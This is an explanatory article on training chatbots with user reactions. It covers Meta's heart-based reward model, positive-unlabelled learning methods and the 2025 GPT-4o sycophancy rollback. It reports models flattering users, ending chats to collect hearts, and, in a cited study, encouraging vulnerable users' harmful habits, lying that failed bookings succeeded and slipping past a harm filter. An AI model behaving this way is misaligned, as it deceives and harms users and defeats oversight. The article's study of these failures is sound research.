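Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. About 0.1% of replies receive one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labelled these replies 1 and all others 0. The label 0 therefore covered both replies that users hated and replies that they liked without reacting.

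Meta also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The researchers compared all three signals with retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. When the share of a user's first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations may not be causal, since someone who likes the chatbot from the start may both click hearts and come back. Meta built its reward model on hearts alone, even though thumbs-down predicted retention nearly as well and is a sign of real dissatisfaction.

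That reward model, P[Love], was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It took a reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and estimated the probability that the reply would get a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples, in which they had raised the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10%.

### Correcting for oversampling

Oversampling makes rare labels easier to learn from. At the natural rate, 88% of batches of 128 examples would contain no hearts. KTO handles a similar imbalance by weighting examples in the policy's loss. Meta instead changed the training data for a separate reward model, which changes what that model's probabilities mean.

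To find 100,000 hearts at a rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 100 million replies, of which 99.9 million have no heart. A training set with 900,000 of those keeps one in 111. For any kind of reply, the odds of a heart in the training set are then 111 times the odds in real use. Repeating the hearted examples instead has the same effect on the odds. If p is the true probability of a heart and q the probability that the reward model learns,

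$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log 111$$

and log 111 is about 4.7. Solving for p gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + 111\,(1-q)}$$

A raw prediction of 10% corresponds to a true probability of 0.1%, one of 50% to 0.9%, and one of 90% to 7.5%.

The correction subtracts 4.7 from the log-odds of every reply, so it doesn't change their order. Using the same correction for every reply is right only if the sampling depended on the label alone. Suppose a developer kept every heart on role-play but only half the hearts on programming answers. The sampling would then raise the log-odds by 4.7 for role-play but by 4.0 for programming, and some programming answers would wrongly rank below role-play replies.

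Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a similar limit. The formula works for simple undersampling but not for SMOTE, which creates new rare examples by blending existing ones and so also changes what the rare class looks like. Liu recommends fitting a small correction on held-out data instead. Several studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that rebalancing made models overestimate the probability of the rare class without ranking examples any better. The problem is easy to miss because none of the 71 experimental papers in the review's own sample reported whether the probabilities were accurate.

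How much this inflation matters depends on how the developer uses the score. Meta's training method generated four replies to a prompt and updated the policy towards the best one. The inflation adds the same constant to all four log-odds, so it doesn't change which reply scores highest. Adding the raw probabilities to another score would be riskier, because the inflation widens the gaps between replies. Replies with true heart rates of 0.1% and 0.2% have raw predictions of 10% and 18%, a gap about 80 times too large.

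Han and colleagues report that the model's calibration curves, which compare predicted with actual rates, looked reasonable. But at the natural rate, their 5,000 held-out conversations would contain about five hearts, too few to check calibration. If they raised the share of hearts in the test set as well, the curves show only that the predictions match that artificial rate.

### Predicting hearts and training for them

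The reward model predicted user behaviour well. It scored a randomly chosen hearted reply above a randomly chosen unhearted one 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score the answers of ten earlier chatbot versions to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured when it tried those versions on users. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end. But a constant error in the scores would not affect the correlation, and none of the ten models had been trained to earn hearts.

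In the next experiment, Han and colleagues did train for hearts. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and combined P[Love] with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on expert annotators' comparisons. Across three runs, all with a KL penalty, they kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on P[Love] to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each resulting model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

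| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row illustrates the calibration problem. The average score of 0.0221 is about 22 times the live rate of 0.1%.

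A 28% increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. The smaller gain is less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned models by user rather than by prompt, and one enthusiastic user can click many hearts.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these scores have no natural zero, so percentages of them mean little. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of replies, so a gap of 0.25 means that the better reply would win about 56% of comparisons. That is a noticeable loss for a gain of three hearts per 10,000 replies. Safety violations rose by 1.4 points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one.

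### How the chatbot changed

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The model trained with the higher weight also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Users often click a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both models trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

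Farewells can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. About 2% more replies contained "bye", and if each of these became twice as likely to earn a heart, the total would rise by about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Removing the farewells would therefore leave the larger change in place, and it would not improve accuracy, since P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

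P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals too, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. The researchers tried to remove the misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but this hardly helped. One likely reason is that deleting examples doesn't add hearts to the refusals that remain. They kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

A later report from another Meta team, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), is more sceptical of using such scores in training. The team developed 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained separate models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation, and concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation,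 where flattery is common, and to skip it after a useful clarifying question. The ratio of positive to negative labels also differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a predictor could score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.

Nie and colleagues used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only as extra scores when selecting examples for fine-tuning. Their main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, but it could be over-optimised too. In the twelfth version, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, yet one of the two measures of user engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely moved. Afterwards, the team aimed to keep that rate below 65%.

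### Silence as an unlabelled example

The deeper problem with P[Love] is that replies without a heart are labeled 0, as if the user disapproved of them. On BlenderBot 3, most messages without a reaction were good. If about 80% of Meta AI's replies satisfied their users, then about 80% of the replies labeled 0 were satisfactory.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of dataset positive and unlabelled. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Likewise, a reply without a heart may have disappointed the user or pleased someone who never clicks hearts.

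Assume that only satisfied users click hearts. For a prompt and reply x,

$$P(\text{heart}\mid x) = P(\text{satisfied}\mid x)\times P(\text{heart}\mid \text{satisfied},\,x)$$

The last factor is the propensity score. If it is the same for every reply, a model trained with silence as 0 still ranks replies correctly. If one satisfied user in 800 clicks a heart, every predicted probability is 1/800 of the probability of satisfaction, and multiplying by 800 recovers it. This step has to come after the correction for oversampling, which only restores the probability of a heart.

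Bekker and Davis show that the ranking stays correct even when response rates vary, as long as users become more likely to respond as a reply becomes more clearly good. It fails when the response rate depends on something else, such as the subject or the moment in the conversation. Suppose a farewell satisfies 90% of users and 0.2% of those click a heart, while a correct answer about tax satisfies 95% and 0.02% of those click. The heart rates are 0.18% and 0.019%, so P[Love] would score the farewell far higher, although the tax answer satisfies more people.

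*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) deals with propensities that vary in this way. A developer who knows these propensities can correct the bias but, as with likes and dislikes, needs more than the log to determine them.

The same reasoning applies to flag-only feedback with the labels reversed. If users flag one in 50 bad answers, whatever the subject, and never flag good ones, a predicted flag rate of 0.4% means a 20% chance that the answer is bad. If they flag insults more readily than wrong dates, answers with wrong dates will look better than they should in a ranking by predicted flag rate.

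Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from single labelled answers instead of pairs. Using Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, they kept one answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. Accuracy at ranking answers fell by only about 3%. But every 0 came from an annotator's judgment, so the result doesn't show that treating silence as a 0 works equally well.

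### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method, ImplicitRM, that estimates the two factors separately. One predictor estimates the probability s that the user was satisfied, and another the probability a that the user would respond. The paper's main example of a response is copying an answer. A copied answer counts as fully good. An answer that nobody copied counts as partly good, in proportion to the chance that a satisfied user stayed silent:

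$$P(\text{satisfied}\mid\text{silent}) = \frac{s\,(1-a)}{1 - s\,a}$$

With s = 0.8, if users seldom copy good answers of this kind (a = 0.1), a silent example counts as 78% good and 22% bad. If they nearly always copy good ones (a = 0.9), silence is stronger evidence that the answer was bad, and the example counts as only 29% good. Training alternates between calculating these shares and updating both predictors.

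The method assumes that anyone who copies an answer is satisfied with it, which rules out mistaken clicks. It also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user responds does not depend on whether that user was satisfied.

Even under these assumptions, the log doesn't determine s and a. With s = 0.8 and a = 0.1, users copy 8% of answers. The copied answers count as fully good and the other 92% as 78% good, which averages to 80%, the starting value of s. With s = 0.1 and a = 0.8, users also copy 8% of answers, and the same calculation gives 10%, again the starting value of s. Both pairs of values therefore fit the data, and training leaves either pair unchanged. The two predictors have the same design and are interchangeable in the formula, so the log can't be used to tell which one represents satisfaction. The paper's proof that its loss is unbiased assumes that the estimated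 shares are already correct.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on the same three datasets used to test propensity weighting, simulating silent users from known quality labels. The figures are again the share of the variation in quality that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as bad | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Best competing method | 28% | 48% | 75% |
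| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

These gains are large, but the simulation left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that satisfied users may respond more often to some answers than to others. The researchers hid positive labels at random until a chosen share remained, so every satisfied user was equally likely to respond, whatever the answer. In that case, counting silence as bad should still rank answers correctly. Its low scores may come largely from predicted probabilities that are too small, which this measure penalises even when the ranking is right. The lowest response rate tested, one satisfied user in ten, was also far above the rate for hearts.

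When trained with ImplicitRM's reward model, Qwen2.5-7B also gave safe answers to more of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of attempts to elicit harmful content. It answered 92.6% safely, compared with 83.8% when trained with a reward model that counted silence as disapproval. But the judge counted any firm refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### C-BPO

Another method subtracts an overall share of good examples from the unlabelled data instead of estimating how likely each user is to respond. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* to make a model write like a particular person. They treated that person's texts as good examples and other people's texts as unlabelled, since the latter also contain plenty that the person would accept, such as correct grammar and relevant facts.

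Their method, C-BPO, starts from the BCO loss for single good and bad examples. Let L⁻ be the average loss when a set of texts carries the label "bad", and α the share of the other people's texts that resembles the target person's. The loss on the remaining texts, which differ from the target's, is then

$$\frac{L^-_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,L^-_{\text{target}}}{1-\alpha}$$

With an α of 0.4, a loss of 0.9 on the others' texts and a loss of 1.2 on the target's give a result of 0.7. The method replaces any negative result with zero, because a flexible model could otherwise keep lowering its loss by overfitting.

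The formula assumes that the other people's texts are a mixture of this kind, and that the target's texts are typical of the acceptable part. Ma and colleagues concede that this isn't exactly true, since the two sets come from different people, but argue that it holds approximately for shared features of the writing. They estimate α with a classifier that separates the target's texts from everyone else's. If its average score is 0.8 on the target's held-out texts and 0.2 on other people's, α is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

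They tested the method with Mistral-7B on five writing tasks. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure word overlap with what the person wrote.

| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on own texts | 37.8 | 31.9 | 27.8 | 20.3 | 51.0 |
| KTO, others' texts as bad | 37.0 | 29.8 | 26.9 | 19.1 | 49.1 |
| BCO, others' texts as bad | 37.3 | 31.5 | 27.2 | 19.7 | 50.7 |
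| C-BPO | 39.8 | 35.3 | 29.1 | 21.5 | 53.9 |

On every task, counting unlabelled texts as bad gave worse results than ignoring them, while C-BPO gained 1.2 to 3.4 points from the same texts. KTO and BCO did especially badly when the other people wrote much like the target, which is when the largest amount of acceptable writing is labelled "bad".

Ma and colleagues did not test C-BPO on reactions to a chatbot, where a much larger share of the unlabelled data would be good. Suppose that 80% of silent replies are good, and that the "bad" loss is 0.9 on silent replies and 1.0 on hearted ones. The formula then gives a loss of 0.5 on the replies that are actually bad. If the developer overestimates the good share, α, as 0.9, the result is zero, and the model learns nothing from the silent replies.

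## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: thumbs as a training reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Meta's reward for hearts had produced needless farewells in a test, while OpenAI released its update on a service with 500 million weekly users.

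### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of the update. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and newer data. OpenAI had tested many of these changes separately first.

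The finished model did well in offline tests, which score answers to a fixed set of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users. One measure in such a test is the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test shared a bias with the new reward and was unlikely to expose it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

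*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from employees. Users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release, but OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it.

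The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

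### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including the thumbs reward, had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept the model from becoming too sycophantic. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

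Changes that look harmless individually can do this together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the combined reward is 0.20 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.12, and any two leave 0.04. With all three, the flattering answer's reward is 0.04 higher, and training starts to favour it.

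OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If so, thumbs-up clicks may have done more damage than thumbs-down clicks.

The new reward can't explain all of the flattery. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the late-March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI did not give the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down clicks or the weight of the new reward in either of its statements. The case is evidence that thumbs are biased towards agreement, but it does not show whether an imbalance between the two labels played any part.

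### Dislikes of correct answers

A thumbs-down can mark an error, or it can mark a correct answer that the user didn't want to hear. Imagine 1,000 conversations in which the user states a false belief. The model corrects half of these users and agrees with the other half, and a few of them click:

| Answer | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 500 correct answers that contradict the user | 5 | 20 |
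| 500 wrong answers that agree with the user | 15 | 5 |

Only 5 of the 25 thumbs-down clicks mark errors. Training against all 25 penalizes corrections four times as much as false agreement, so the model learns to agree. If users had given a thumbs-down to false agreement more often than to corrections, the same training would have made the model more honest.

Reweighting the two labels does not help. Let each thumbs-up have weight λ_D and each thumbs-down weight λ_U, as in KTO. At the start of training, the net push is 5λ_D − 20λ_U on corrections and 15λ_D − 5λ_U on agreement. Agreement is ahead by

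$$(15\lambda_D - 5\lambda_U) - (5\lambda_D - 20\lambda_U) = 10\lambda_D + 15\lambda_U$$

which is positive for any positive weights. Setting λ_D to 1.25 gives the two labels equal total weight, but the push is then −13.75 on corrections and +13.75 on agreement. Discarding the thumbs-up clicks leaves −20 and −5. A larger log with the same click rates would only teach the same lesson more reliably.

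The developer needs to know whether the user's belief was true. If a fact-checker removed the 20 dislikes of corrections and the 15 likes of false agreement, corrections would score +5 and false agreement −5. How often real users dislike correct answers is uncertain. Crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that BlenderBot 3's users disliked, but some of those dislikes were careless or malicious.

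Optimisation can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the best policy under a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β. Their result implies that training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a false belief by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}$$

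where both averages are over the original model's answers. As with refusals, a small but constant advantage in reward has a much larger effect when β is small.

A few highly rated flattering answers can make a model more likely to agree with users, even when corrections have the higher average reward. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.4 and the tenth scores 0.9. With β = 1, the odds of agreement fall by about 4%. With β = 0.1, they rise nearly sixfold, which can't be predicted from the average rewards because the exponential gives the rare high score so much weight.

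Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement, and this bias changed behaviour in every configuration. The penalty addresses the bias directly, but a developer still has to identify which prompts contain a false belief, or the model will also learn to withhold agreement when the user is right.

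### Manipulating the users who reward it

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the problem can go beyond flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current model held new conversations, another language model rated them as a user might, and the researchers applied KTO to the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of the conversations. They gave good and bad examples nearly equal total weight, with a ratio of 1.05, so an imbalance between labels cannot explain the results.

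The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- Users described a harmful habit to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and rewarded encouragement.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed out of their sight.
- Users wondered whether to try something risky, such as gambling.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged drug use and violence, left out the dangers of risky choices and endorsed extreme political views. Users who heard about a booking error tended to give a thumbs-down, even though the answer was correct, so the model also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

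The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others' suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98% did not prevent this, because a model that can tell users apart can learn a separate response for each kind. The descriptions did not have to call anyone gullible for this to happen.

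Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF into the training data, which helped little even when these examples made up 75% of it. One reason may be that many of the preferred answers in both datasets are themselves harmful. The added examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the harmful behaviour harder to detect.

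The other remedy was a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to check each conversation and remove those it judged harmful, whatever the user's rating. In one variant, the researchers used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant was consistently best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler behaviour, so training continued to reward it.

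Ordinary tests also missed much of the damage. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The results also held for Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

No real person rated any of these conversations, and the researchers concede that the task about risky choices was unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful answers and can be recognized from what they write, but not how many such users there are.

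### What real users reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026, *Who's in Charge?*) used a model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. All three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than rated interactions did on average.

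Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when they had acted on Claude's judgments or sent messages it had written, often because they already regretted doing so. So thumbs seem to reflect this kind of harm mainly after the user has noticed it.

The comparison isn't controlled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports better-controlled experiments. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again than those who used a less sycophantic one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

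Other preference data shows a weaker and less uniform bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three datasets in which people chose between answers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

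| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the claims are true. The worst figure, +23.4, comes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble people clicking thumbs in a chatbot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reweighting such data by the validity and content of the user's claim, the kind of information that the invented log above lacks. They also found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models, which supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can add to sycophancy.

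Models can also become sycophantic before they are trained on feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example answers, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

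In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every pretrained model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, but that models mostly did not abandon an answer when the user objected until later training. Yang and colleagues, however, found that pretrained models abandoned 59 to 78% of their correct answers under pressure. This difference may be because their test used a series of increasingly forceful objections. Neither study tested a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but their results are consistent with the April update having strengthened a tendency to agree that GPT-4o already had.

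### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and let some volunteers try models early. In its first statement, it had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

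According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5, released that August, directly against sycophancy by scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On an offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. If the test used the same grader as the training, the improvement may be partly specific to that grader. Early measurements on real traffic are better evidence, though they are also OpenAI's own. Sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

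Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at a related task, detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI updated the model again in October 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a new test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, a subject the release process in May had not covered.

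Some users called the less flattering model cold. OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 warmer, with phrases such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the developer forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company still had a commercial reason to favour answers that people like.

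The behaviour persists in later models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, taken together, were flattering and agreeable on average across 30 tasks. The pooled figures don't show how much better GPT-5.2 was, but a comparison of models over time found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy.
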